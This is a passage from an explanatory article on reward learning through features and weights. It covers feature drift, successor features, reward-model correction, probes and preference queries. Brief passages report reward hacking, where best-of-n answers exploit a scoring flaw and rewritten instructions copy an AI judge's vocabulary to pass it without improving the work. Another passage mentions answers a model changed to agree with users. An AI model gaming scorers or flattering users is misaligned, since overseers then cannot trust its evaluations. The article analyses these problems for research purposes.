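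The 2026 paper trains policies to maximise this bound, which amounts to optimising performance under the worst reward with the given correlation. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and optimises performance under the worst weights. The researchers tested both in simulations that include traffic control and a pandemic. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits a political cost that counts as heavily as infections in the true reward. Both versions had better worst cases than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The linear version did best when the test used only the features included in its training. When the test added features of the true reward that were missing from that training, the linear version's performance declined, while the general version's hardly changed.

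Keeping an agent close to its starting policy doesn't help if the proxy is already wrong near that policy. Suppose that 1% of a language model's answers exploit a flaw in the scoring and get the top score. If a developer samples 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will exploit the flaw 63% of the time, although every answer came from the original model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues more generally that distance from the starting policy doesn't determine how badly an agent can exploit a flaw. He also reports that a change to the written instructions of a production system for identifying defects raised the share of its explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

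### Finding neglected features

Limits on optimisation make a missing feature less harmful, but they also reduce what the agent can achieve. The other approach is to find the missing feature. This is easier when the robot can compute the feature but its teachers have neglected it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. From the demonstrations, the robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person was just busy with the cup.

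Merker and colleagues give each feature its own level of attention βᵢ:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(path)).

If βᵢ is 0, every value of wᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. The method looks for such features in four steps:

1. Measure how much each feature's total varies across the demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady when they pay attention to it.
2. Compare this with simulated policies that do and don't optimise the feature, since some features naturally vary more than others.
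3. Choose the most probable set of neglected features. A language model's judgement of what matters in the task keeps the robot from asking about irrelevant ones.
4. Name these features to the person and ask for new demonstrations that take them into account.

In simulation and with a real robot arm, this recovered people's rewards significantly better than asking at random. It could still miss that a person was neglecting a feature if that feature hardly varies. For example, if the laptop is always at the far end of the table, the robot may conclude that the person was controlling the distance to it.

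Giving new demonstrations means more work for someone who has already found the task hard. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two movements that differ in the neglected feature and asks which is better. The robot keeps its estimates for well-demonstrated weights, starts afresh on neglected ones and assumes that the weights on irrelevant features are close to zero. In simulation, the learned rewards led to results 13.0% better than those from standard questioning after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature to look at improved the learned reward further, although here the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features.

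Such directions can also backfire. In simulations where only one feature had been neglected, telling people to attend to it alone helped at first but then made the results worse. Their answers showed which values of that feature they liked, but not how much of the other features they would give up for it, which is what a weight has to express.

### Teaching features that the robot lacks

Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so neither can find a feature that isn't on the list. Feedback that no weights can explain, such as the owner's contradictory reactions to fast work, suggests that a feature is missing. If these contradictions keep recurring, they are unlikely to be noise.

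Demonstrations can give a similar clue. Fast-careful lies exactly halfway between careful-careful and fast-fast on parcels and energy, so no weights on those two features make it the only best plan. An owner who always chooses it must care about something else. Haug and colleagues proved more generally that if the set of totals has a smooth boundary and the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent.

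In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) developed a way for people to teach a robot the missing feature directly. The person guides the robot's arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. Bobu and colleagues call this a feature trace. The person doesn't have to give the feature numerical values, because the robot assumes only that it decreases along the trace. Each pair of points on the trace gives a comparison, so 20 points give 190 comparisons. The robot fits a neural network to these comparisons, adds the network's output to the list of features and only then learns the weights.

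Learning the feature separately took less data and generalised better than learning the whole reward at once from the robot's raw state. The advantage was less clear when the traces came from novices working in a simulator. Some features are also easier to trace than others. Showing a robot how to move away from a laptop is easier than showing it how to slow down by varying degrees near objects.

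A robot may also have the right feature in the wrong form. Distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is cold, so no fixed weight on distance is right in both cases. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) keep the weight fixed and learn how the feature should change with the situation. They ask people in which of two situations the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the two count as equal however close the arm is, so the learned feature stops varying with distance when the stove is off. With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as standard methods to reach the same accuracy. Each test environment had only three features, and where context affected just one of them, the researchers assumed that users could say which.

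## What happens when the features change and the weights stay fixed?

A feature may become inaccurate after somebody sets its weight, because neural networks often continue training. Suppose the parcel robot's owner has set the weights to (1, −3, −0.2), and further training then shrinks the damage feature to a quarter of its size. Its value after fast work in room 2 is now 0.5 instead of 2.

| Plan | Feature totals after the change | Score with the old weights | True score |
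|---|---|---|---|
| careful-careful | (6, 0, 3) | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| fast-careful | (8, 0, 3.5) | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| careful-fast | (8, 0.5, 3.5) | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| fast-fast | (10, 0.5, 4) | 7.7 | 3.2 |

The robot now works fast in both rooms. Its weights are unchanged, but it behaves as if its owner's damage weight were −0.75. Changing the damage weight to −12 would restore all four scores.

Feature drift is a change in what the features compute or track while the weights on them stay fixed. It can happen in four ways:

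- The new features are an invertible linear map of the old ones, φ′ = Mφ. They carry the same information in another form, as in the table.
- The new features no longer distinguish some situations that the old ones did.
- The network stays the same but meets inputs unlike those it learned from. For example, a damage feature that responds to the sound of breaking glass stays at zero when the robot tears a sack of flour.
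- The features have changed, but the agent still uses successor features ψ that it computed from the old ones.

A blocked door is a different problem because it makes ψ wrong even if φ is unchanged. A later section covers concepts that turn out to refer to nothing when an agent's understanding improves.

### Which changes new weights can undo

If M has an inverse, then φ = M⁻¹φ′, and

w·φ = w·(M⁻¹φ′) = (M⁻ᵀw)·φ′,

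where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The weights w′ = M⁻ᵀw therefore give every step its old reward and every policy its old value. In the example, M divides damage by 4 and leaves the other features alone, so M⁻ᵀ multiplies the damage weight by 4.

Sometimes a weight has to change although its own feature has not, so checking that feature alone would not reveal the problem. Suppose the parcel feature starts to count broken pieces, so that each unit of damage adds 1 to it. The corrected weights are (1, −4, −0.2), where the extra point of penalty for damage cancels the point that the robot would otherwise earn for each unit of damage.

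A mathematically exact correction can also be useless in practice because it amplifies noise. If the damage feature shrinks to a hundredth of its size, its weight has to be −300, which multiplies any noise in the reading by 300. A random error of 0.02 then changes the score by 6 points, as much as all the damage in room 2.

If the damage reading is stuck at zero, no weights can help, because fast-careful and careful-fast then have the same totals. In general, some w′ restores the reward for every possible feature vector exactly when M has zero teaching risk, as Haug and colleagues define it.

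Some changes preserve all the information in the features but leave no set of weights that produces the right penalties. If the damage feature becomes the square of the damage, taking a square root still recovers the damage. But 1, 2 and 3 units of damage now give feature values of 1, 4 and 9, and no fixed weight turns those into penalties of 3, 6 and 9.

An agent that knows M can also convert its stored successor features from ψ to Mψ without relearning them, because the expectation of Mφ is M times the expectation of φ. If it applies new weights to unconverted totals, however, it can score plans wrongly. Suppose the owner now wants a damage weight of −0.5 and correctly enters −2 to allow for the shrunken reading. If the robot applies −2 to totals it stored before the change, fast-fast scores 5.2 instead of the 8.2 that −0.5 would correctly give, and the robot slows down in room 2 unnecessarily.

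### How much drift can cost

If the weights stay fixed and the drifted score w·φ′ stays within δ of w·φ at every step, the bound for an incomplete list of features applies with δ in place of ε. Every policy's value shifts by at most δ/(1−γ), so the agent loses at most 2δ/(1−γ) in value. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can lead to a loss of up to 2.

For the parcel robot, δ is 4.5, because fast work in room 2 now scores 4.5 points too high. Over two undiscounted steps, the bound allows a loss of up to 18 points, but the actual loss is 4.1. Comparing the chosen plan with the best plan gives a tighter limit. The drift adds 4.5 points to the chosen plan's score and nothing to the best plan's, so the loss can't exceed 4.5. If the drift had raised every plan's score equally, it would have caused no loss.

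The bound depends on w·(φ′ − φ), not on the total size of the change in the features. Even a large change leaves δ at zero if it is orthogonal to w.

An agent that plans with its features can also go wrong in another way. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that predict both the reward and the next features linearly from the present features. They proved that the error in a policy's value is at most

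(ε_r + γε_p‖v‖)/(1−γ),

where ε_r is the largest error in the predicted reward, ε_p is the largest error in the expected next features, and v is the vector that turns features into long-run value. So even if w still gives the right reward for each step, drift can do harm by making the agent's predictions of its next features wrong.

### When features collapse

Many agents learn φ and ψ at the same time. The obvious method is to adjust both until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree, by reducing

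‖φ(s′) + γψ(s′,a′) − ψ(s,a)‖².

*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can reduce the temporal-difference error for successor features to zero without learning anything about its environment. It can do this by making the features φ the same vector c in every state and the successor features ψ always equal to c/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, for example, φ can be 1 everywhere and ψ 10 everywhere, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. All actions then have the same value under any weights. Researchers call this most extreme loss of information representation collapse. In a small two-room world, Chua and colleagues found that the successor features of different states became nearly identical during training.

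They address this by training the network to predict value. Training adjusts ψ, and the shared layers that also produce φ, until w·ψ(s,a) is close to the reward plus γ times the best w·ψ at the next state. Separately, it fits w so that w·φ predicts the reward. Constant features can't do either, because rewards differ between states. The method holds φ fixed while it fits w. Learning suffered when the researchers stopped holding φ fixed, and earlier work had found that fitting both φ and w to rare rewards can drive the features towards zero.

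The agents learned from images, and their tasks changed during training. In mazes and with simulated robots, the new method generally did as well as or better than the alternatives. When slippery floors in some rooms of a maze replaced at least 30% of moves, agents using the other ways of learning successor features failed to learn the second task well. The drawback of the method is that rewards now shape the features, so training doesn't make the network represent anything that has never affected a reward.

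Agents that learn their features before they receive any rewards can't use this method. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that the usual safeguard in latent prediction, an older copy of the network as the target, prevents complete collapse, but that the features of different states still grow more alike as training continues. The agent can then express fewer rewards. They added the penalty

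‖E[φφᵀ] − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. It is smallest when different features don't overlap and all have the same average size. Even a small penalty significantly improved the results. With it, this simple method roughly matched more complex ones, though not on every task. A simulated four-legged robot scored 733 at jumping, against 567 with forward-backward features, but a two-legged one scored 493 at flips, against 977. On recorded data that covered few behaviours, the method beat the others on five of six tasks.

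Chua and colleagues had tried a similar penalty and found that it impeded learning. The results may differ because Jajoo and colleagues need features that suit any later reward, which makes variety valuable in itself, whereas Chua and colleagues' agents only had to learn the tasks they were given.

*TD-JEPA* proves that its features don't collapse, but only under idealised training in which the predictor is always the best one for the current features. Nikulski and colleagues warn that collapse is a risk when extending their method to learned features.

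Another option is to choose features whose totals need no learning. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) uses eigenvectors of the transition matrix, which are features whose expected value at the next step is a fixed multiple λ of their present value. The discounted total is then

ψᵢ = φᵢ + γλᵢφᵢ + γ²λᵢ²φᵢ + … = φᵢ/(1−γλᵢ),

and only w remains to be fitted. But a transition matrix belongs to one environment and one policy, so a change in either can invalidate both the features and the multipliers.

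### Reward models and responses they never saw

A reward model can become inaccurate even if its network doesn't change, as reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the responses that people judged. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that more data of the original kind would not solve this. A reward model generally can't represent people's judgements exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the data, and a different approximation would be best for the responses that the policy gives later. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, because it misses the right answer even with unlimited data.

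The parcel robot without a damage feature has the same problem. When three quarters of the fast work in its sample took place in room 1, regression gave fast work an average reward of 3.1. If the robot then works fast equally often in both rooms, the right average is 1.6. The robot can find this without any new rewards, by counting each old observation in proportion to how much more common it has become. Fast work in room 1 has gone from three quarters of the total to half, so each observation of it counts 2/3. Fast work in room 2 has gone from a quarter to half, so each observation counts double. The new average is

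(3/4 × 2/3) × 4.6 + (1/4 × 2) × (−1.4) = 1.6.

The robot therefore switches to careful work, which is an improvement, but it still can't follow the best plan because it can't detect damage.

This technique is importance weighting. For two responses y and y′ to a prompt x, Ackermann and colleagues give people's comparison the weight

π(y|x) π(y′|x) / (π₁(y|x) π₁(y′|x)),

where π₁ is the starting policy and π the current one. They train the policy for a while, refit the reward model with these weights, and repeat. They also change the usual penalty, so that it holds the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original one. The table shows how often the final responses beat reference responses, according to a larger reward model that stood in for people throughout.

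| Task | Language model | Standard training | With correction, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the importance weights. The raw weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues flatten them, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. A comparison that has become a million times as probable then counts at most about 1.4% more. In a single-run test on summaries, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing the penalty without refitting the reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three.

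Importance weighting also needs the starting policy's probability for every response in the data. It can only reweight responses that someone has already judged, so it can't help if the policy learns a trick that appears in none of them.

### Tests with linear probes

Researchers can test fixed weights on changing features by fitting a linear probe to one version of a language model and applying it unchanged to the next. Tsatsos (2026) did this with probes that detect harmful requests, in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The training prompts included harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Each base model had two successors, one trained on a stronger model's written reasoning and one trained for chat. The table shows how often a probe fitted to the base model scores a random unsafe prompt above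 a random safe one, where guessing gives 50%.

| Base model | Base model | Reasoning successor | Chat successor | Base model, prompts from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.8% | 87.5% | 87.2% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.8% | 89.7% | 92.5% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.9% | 90.3% | 92.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 84.0% |

Changing the model made almost no difference, while changing the source of the prompts caused a drop of 9 to 24 percentage points. Cut-offs transferred even less well. A cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second.

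The features had moved between models, with the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotating by 17° to 35°. In the reasoning models, a simple calculation from the angle predicts that the old probe would keep 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, but it kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation is probably in directions that the probe gives no weight to.

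Probes for truth show a similar weakness when the subject changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, including facts about the world, facts within fiction and logical inferences. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the other four. But on answers that a model had changed to agree with the user, such probes scored about 55%, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on all the kinds, including these answers, did well on every one. So the hidden states contained the information, but the narrower training data had led to the wrong weights.

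Further training of the model did matter here. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 74% on these answers in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 62% in the chat version.

Ying and colleagues also found a good way to predict whether weights will carry over to new data. The ordinary cosine between the weight vectors of two probes accounted for 56% of the variation in performance. A modified cosine accounted for 98%:

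w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. It ignores disagreements between the weight vectors in directions where the hidden states hardly vary.

The stage of training at which the weights are fitted also matters. According to *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), feature directions keep moving after the features have acquired their meaning, and settle only late in training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) followed one probe direction through the training of two Olmo models. The cosine between the base model's direction and the later ones was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger, but the directions from the three later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. In *When Role-playing, Do Models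 Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers trained a model to play 30 characters and refitted a truth probe for each. The results suggest that the truth direction largely survived.

Even when features keep their directions, they may become active on different text. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders trained on base models to the chat versions of the same models. The old features still described the new hidden states well. But on the roughly one token in seven where the two versions' hidden states differed most, only 10% to 50% of the active features were the same. Weights on these features would still refer to the same directions but would take effect on different text.

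### Freezing, refitting, aligning and monitoring

The simplest remedy is to stop the features from changing. Jajoo and colleagues freeze theirs before they train ψ. A designer has to freeze every layer that contributes to the features. Zhang and colleagues did not do this in their reward model. A less strict remedy is to penalise departures from the original features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that such a penalty kept the features of an image network almost unchanged, whereas ordinary fine-tuning altered them fundamentally.

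Freezing the features protects old weights on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, and it prevents the agent from learning a feature it lacks. Lehnert and Littman's work shows when old features are enough for a new task. Suppose an agent in a three-by-three grid earns a reward in the right-hand column, and its features record only which column it is in. These features would still be enough if the reward moved to the left-hand column, but not if it moved to the top row, because cells in the same column would no longer be equivalent.

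An agent whose surroundings keep changing can't freeze everything it has learned, but it can learn more slowly. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* describes agents that keep several copies of ψ in a chain, from fast-learning to slow-learning, and pull each copy towards its neighbours. In tests where floors gradually became more or less slippery and robots' bodies became heavier or lighter, stabilising the network worked better than resetting parts of it to make room for new learning. Stabilising worked better still when applied to ψ instead of action values.

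Refitting accepts that the features change and corrects the weights. The designer keeps a set of anchor cases with known scores and runs the regression again after each update. The parcel robot's three known rewards, for careful work and for fast work in each room, can serve as anchors. With the shrunken damage reading, the equations are

3a + 1.5c = 2.7, 5a + 2c = 4.6 and 5a + 0.5b + 2c = −1.4,

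and their only solution is (a, b, c) = (1, −12, −0.2). If the damage reading is stuck at zero, the last two anchors have the same features but different scores, so no weights fit. A poor fit on the anchors therefore warns the designer that new weights are not enough.

The anchors have to vary in every feature that matters. If none of them involves damage, any damage weight will fit them equally well. With thousands of features, the designer needs many anchors or some assumption that restricts the weights. A perfect fit to the anchors also doesn't show that the weighted sum is right for kinds of input they leave out, such as torn sacks of flour.

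Alignment needs no scores. The designer runs the old and new networks on the same inputs, finds the matrix A for which Aφ′ comes closest to φ, and uses Aᵀw as the new weights. When φ′ = Mφ, this recovers M⁻ᵀw. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses a learned map of this kind between two language models of different sizes. Probes from the smaller model worked reasonably well on the larger one in most tests. The exceptions were tests involving code and language, where refitting the probes solved the problem. Alignment reproduces the old readings, including their mistakes. The fit can also be good on average but poor on rare inputs, which may matter most.

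Monitoring only detects drift, and what it can detect depends on the measure. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses one fixed dictionary of sparse features for every saved version of a model and records how each feature's average activation changes. But an average can hide a serious change. If the robot's damage reading moved from room 2 to room 1, its average could stay the same even though the robot would now hurry in the wrong room. Comparing whole hidden states is even cruder, since *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that they stay closely aligned even after substantial fine-tuning that disrupts individual features. Some common similarity measures also ignore rotations by design, although a rotation can ruin a fixed set of weights.

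A probe can also keep working when the model's behaviour changes, because the model may start to use the same information differently. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) added 2,000 labelled examples to a model's training data, each stating whether a person or an AI system had written a news text. The model's answers about who had written a text improved for newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong for chat messages. Probes on the hidden states for the texts themselves changed little.

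The measure closest to the bound is the change in the score itself, w·φ′ − w·φ, on a fixed set of inputs. Computing it requires keeping only the old network and the weights. But the largest change in a sample is only a lower limit on δ, and an agent that maximises the drifted score tends to seek situations where that score has risen most.

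## Does a separate set of weights make an agent easier to inspect and correct?

An agent that keeps its weights separate from its world model stores its owner's preferences in a short list of numbers. The owner can read the list, compare it with another agent's and change an entry without retraining anything else.

The owner of the parcel robot can even check the list without running the robot. Write a, b and c for the weights on parcels, damage and energy. Fast-careful is the only best plan in the two rooms exactly when

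2a + 0.5c > 0 and 2a + 2b + 0.5c < 0,

because hurrying has to pay in room 1, where nothing breaks, and must not pay in room 2. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) proves that checks like this work more generally. The inequalities enclose a region with flat sides, and an agent whose weights lie inside it is aligned with its owner. An owner who can't see the weights can test the agent's rewards, its values or its preferences between courses of action instead.

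The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally on its weights and has the same features as its owner. A robot can also pass the check for these two rooms and behave badly elsewhere. The weights (1, −2.125, 0.25), which the projection method found from a demonstration, satisfy both inequalities, although they reward energy use.

### Narrowing down the weights with questions

People who can't state exact weights can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. If A and B have feature totals Φ_A and Φ_B, a preference for A means that

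w·(Φ_A − Φ_B) > 0.

Each answer rules out every weight vector on one side of a plane. The region of weight vectors that remains represents the agent's uncertainty about its owner's values.

Suppose the robot knows that a parcel is worth 1 point and that the damage weight is somewhere between −10 and 0. It asks whether five extra parcels are worth one unit of damage, with the same energy use. The owner, whose damage weight is −3, says yes, so the weight is above −5. The robot then asks whether five extra parcels are worth two units of damage. The owner says no, so the weight is below −2.5. Each question halves the range, so after ten questions the range is about 0.01 wide.

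Good questions are harder to find when there are many weights. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) picks the question for which even the less helpful answer removes as much of the region as possible. This rule favours questions whose answers are equally likely, which *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) identified as a flaw. If the robot shows its owner two identical trips, both answers are equally likely under any weights, so the rule rates the question highly even though the answer reveals nothing. The rule also tends to select pairs that are nearly equal in value, which people find hard to judge. Choosing questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about w, avoids questions whose answers reveal nothing.

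*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses information gain and lets the robot generate new environments to ask about. The robot samples very different weight vectors that are still plausible, plans the best path for each, and looks for an environment in which comparing two of these paths is most informative. In simulation, the correlation between learned and true rewards passed 0.95 within four questions in a moon-landing game and within ten when a robot carried coffee across a cluttered table.

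Tung and colleagues also tested the method with 25 people, who answered six questions per task. The median correlation was 0.97 for the table and 0.78 for a delivery route, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 when the robot chose among randomly generated movements. The researchers had set the weights themselves, told participants what to prefer, and scored the results against those weights. The study therefore shows that people can convey a weighted sum in a few answers, but it doesn't show that their own preferences are weighted sums.

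If the features are wrong, asking more questions eventually stops helping. In simulations from *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner reached 10% error in predicting preferences after 958 questions chosen at random, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a newer rule. With the newer rule, a linear reward model never reached 10% error, while a more flexible model kept improving.

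Comparisons are at least less physically tiring than demonstrations. Merker and colleagues compared people who answered comparison questions with an earlier group who had guided a robot's arm. On average, the first group rated physical demand at 3.8 and the second at 31.7, though the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

### Choosing features before fitting weights

Two methods from 2026 derive the features from a description of the task before addressing the weights. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) have the designer list objectives and ask why each one matters. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, so the objective becomes saving time and the feature becomes the trip's duration in seconds. If there are too many candidate features, an algorithm uses a causal diagram to select the cheapest set that still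 accounts for the rest.

This selection can replace a result with its causes, which is risky. If a designer penalises the robot's speed because speed causes breakages, the robot will still work slowly even after someone has padded all the goods.

To fit the weights, Shi and Knox use a standard technique from optimisation. The agent finds a central point of the region that remains and invents two outcomes whose comparison cuts the region near that point. For n weights, the number of questions is of order

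n log(nR/ε),

where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error that the designer will accept. Doubling the precision therefore adds only about n questions, up to a constant factor. Shi and Knox report no experiments.

Their guarantee holds only if the owner's answers are correct. Suppose the parcel robot's owner mistakenly says no to the first question above. The robot then concludes that the damage weight is between −10 and −5 and never asks about that boundary again. The owner's later answers are all correct and consistent with this range, so the estimate settles at −5 and no contradiction reveals the mistake.

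*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) automates the whole process. One language model plays a person with a stake in the task, another leads the discussion, and together they write a small set of features as computer code. The method then generates feature totals within plausible ranges and collects comparisons between pairs that differ in at most two features. For each pair, it computes the smallest and largest value of w·(Φ_A − Φ_B) over all weights that fit the answers so far. If these have opposite signs, some of the remaining weights rank A higher and others rank B higher. The method next queries the pair on which the weights differ most.

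One test concerned insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. A language model received a written description of the goal and either wrote a reward function directly or answered the method's questions. The table compares how the resulting rewards and the true reward ranked 500 recorded runs, where 1 means the rankings were the same and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Goal | Description | Reward written directly | Features first, then weights |
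|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly low health risk | realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Mainly low health risk | very detailed | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Low cost and low risk of death | realistic | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Low cost and low risk of death | very detailed | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Even a very detailed description didn't help the language model write a good reward for the first goal, but the model could compare outcomes well enough for the new method to find one. On one traffic task, the new method did worse than having the model write the reward directly.

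The choice of features made a large difference. With 2,000 noisy answers computed from the true reward, the method scored 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin goals. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the designed features with the simulator's raw variables, it scored 0.44 and 0.07. No people answered questions in these tests, and few would answer 2,000. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also didn't train agents on the learned rewards, so it is unclear how well the rewards work when an agent strongly optimises them.

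### Treating stated weights as evidence

A designer who writes down weights usually has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent should treat the stated weights as evidence about what the designer wants, and take into account the situations in which the designer tried them.

Suppose the robot's owner tests it in a building where nothing can break and settles on the weights (1, 0, −0.2). If the robot takes these weights literally, it works fast throughout the two rooms with fragile goods, and the owner gets 3.2 points. But any damage weight would have led to the same behaviour in the test building, so the zero is no evidence that the owner is indifferent to damage.

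In the model, designers tend to state weights w̃ that lead to good behaviour in the test setting. If φ̃ contains the expected feature totals that w̃ produces there, the probability that the true weights are w is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before the designer states any weights, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the weights the designer could have stated, so a w that would score every behaviour highly gains no advantage. Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for each alternative, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One of their approximations applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given β demonstrations with totals φ̃.

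The agent then samples weights from this distribution and chooses the plan whose lowest score across the samples is highest. If the parcel robot's other weights are fixed but its damage weight could be anywhere from −3 to 3, the worst-case score is 3.2 for fast-fast and 7.3 for fast-careful, so the robot slows down in room 2.

This kind of caution depends on which feature value counts as zero. Suppose the feature counts goods left intact in room 2, which is 2 after careful work and 0 after fast work. Its weight could again be anywhere from −3 to 3. The worst case is now 1.3 for fast-careful and 9.2 for fast-fast, so the cautious robot breaks the goods. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results when they measured each feature relative to its average in the setting where the designer tried out the weights. All the goods stayed intact in that setting,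 so the robot again treats breaking them as a risky departure from the average.

They tested the method in a grid world where a robot had to reach a target. The designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava, which the designer had not considered. In one version, the robot had a feature for lava, but the training map did not determine its weight. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for all the terrain in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that took the weights literally.

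In harder versions, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was linear in these numbers. All methods did much worse when the reward used the output of a classifier whose only classes were dirt, grass and target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the main solution to be asking the designer follow-up questions. The true reward also has to be close to some weighted sum of the features. If the robot had recorded terrain by its red, green and blue colour values, probably no weights would have expressed the right preferences.

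### Forecasts and limits on feature totals

An agent that stores successor features can report the feature totals it expects from a plan before carrying it out. In a forecast of (10, 2, 4), the 2 is the expected units of damage. These totals don't depend on the weights, so the owner can see the expected damage even if they forgot to give it any weight.

The owner can also put a limit on a total. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, built this into generalised policy improvement. Their agent picks the action that maximises

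maxᵢ [w·ψᵢ(s,a) − λ w_c·ψᵢ(s,a)],

where w_c·ψᵢ is the expected cost under stored policy i, and λ is the price of one unit of cost. The agent finds the price by trial. It picks the best stored policy at the current λ, raises λ if that policy exceeds the limit and lowers λ if there is room to spare.

Suppose the parcel robot's owner allows 0.5 units of expected damage. At λ = 0, fast-fast scores 9.2 but breaks the limit, so λ, the weight on damage, rises. At λ = 0.95, fast-careful scores the same as fast-fast, and above that the robot chooses fast-careful. The owner never has to guess a damage weight. The ideal solution, however, is to work fast in room 2 a quarter of the time, and Feng and colleagues leave guarantees for such randomised policies to later work.

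In one experiment, agents learned 128 tasks in sequence in a four-room world with traps, and the objects' values changed with every task. The agent with limits generally hit fewer traps than two other successor-feature methods, one that added the cost to the reward and one that avoided variable outcomes. Fixing λ at 0 or 1 led to more failures than estimating it. Most remaining failures came from random exploration, and they almost stopped when the researchers switched exploration off after task 64. The method that avoided variable outcomes also skipped objects that gave a reward only 5% of the time, even though those objects never did harm.

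A limit on an expected total doesn't make each trip safe, because the robot can meet its limit of 0.5 by doing 2 units of damage on every fourth trip and none on the others. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that limits on expected cost cannot certify individual actions. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) models text generation as a problem with such limits, where each token is an action. It cites a result that an agent can learn these limits from demonstrations, separately from the reward, as linear functions of feature expectations.

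### When readable numbers mislead

A weight of −3 on "damage" is informative only if the feature tracks damage, and a world model may not learn the features a person wants to weigh. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a robot away from situations resembling a failure the user specifies. Similarity in the world model's internal features predicted failure poorly, so the researchers had to train an extra network to convert those features.

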